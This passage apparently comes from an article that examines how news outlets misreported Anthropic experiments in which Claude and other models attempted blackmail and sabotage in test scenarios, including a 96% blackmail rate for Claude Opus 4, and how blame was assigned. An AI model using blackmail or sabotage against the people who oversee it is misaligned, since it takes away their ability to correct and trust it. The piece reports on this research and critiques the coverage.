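Some reports also misdescribed the experiments. The Next Web wrote that the new training showed fictional AI characters in the same kinds of scenario as the test, but the stories were deliberately about other things, which is why their effect on blackmail was surprising. The article did warn that Anthropic's explanation might be incomplete. IFLScience reported that Claude was "a bit more likely" to attempt blackmail under another name, but the researchers had measured sabotage, and the difference was large. Rogelberg attributed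 the 96% figure to Claude "across 16 models", when it was the rate for Claude Opus 4 and the other models included competitors' products.

The choice of cause also affected whom people blamed. Rogelberg reports that Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's post by asking whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about superintelligent AI, was at fault, and adding "Maybe me too". If the headlines had named the gap in safety training, the obvious people to blame would have been at Anthropic, even though the blackmail would have depended on the same factors.
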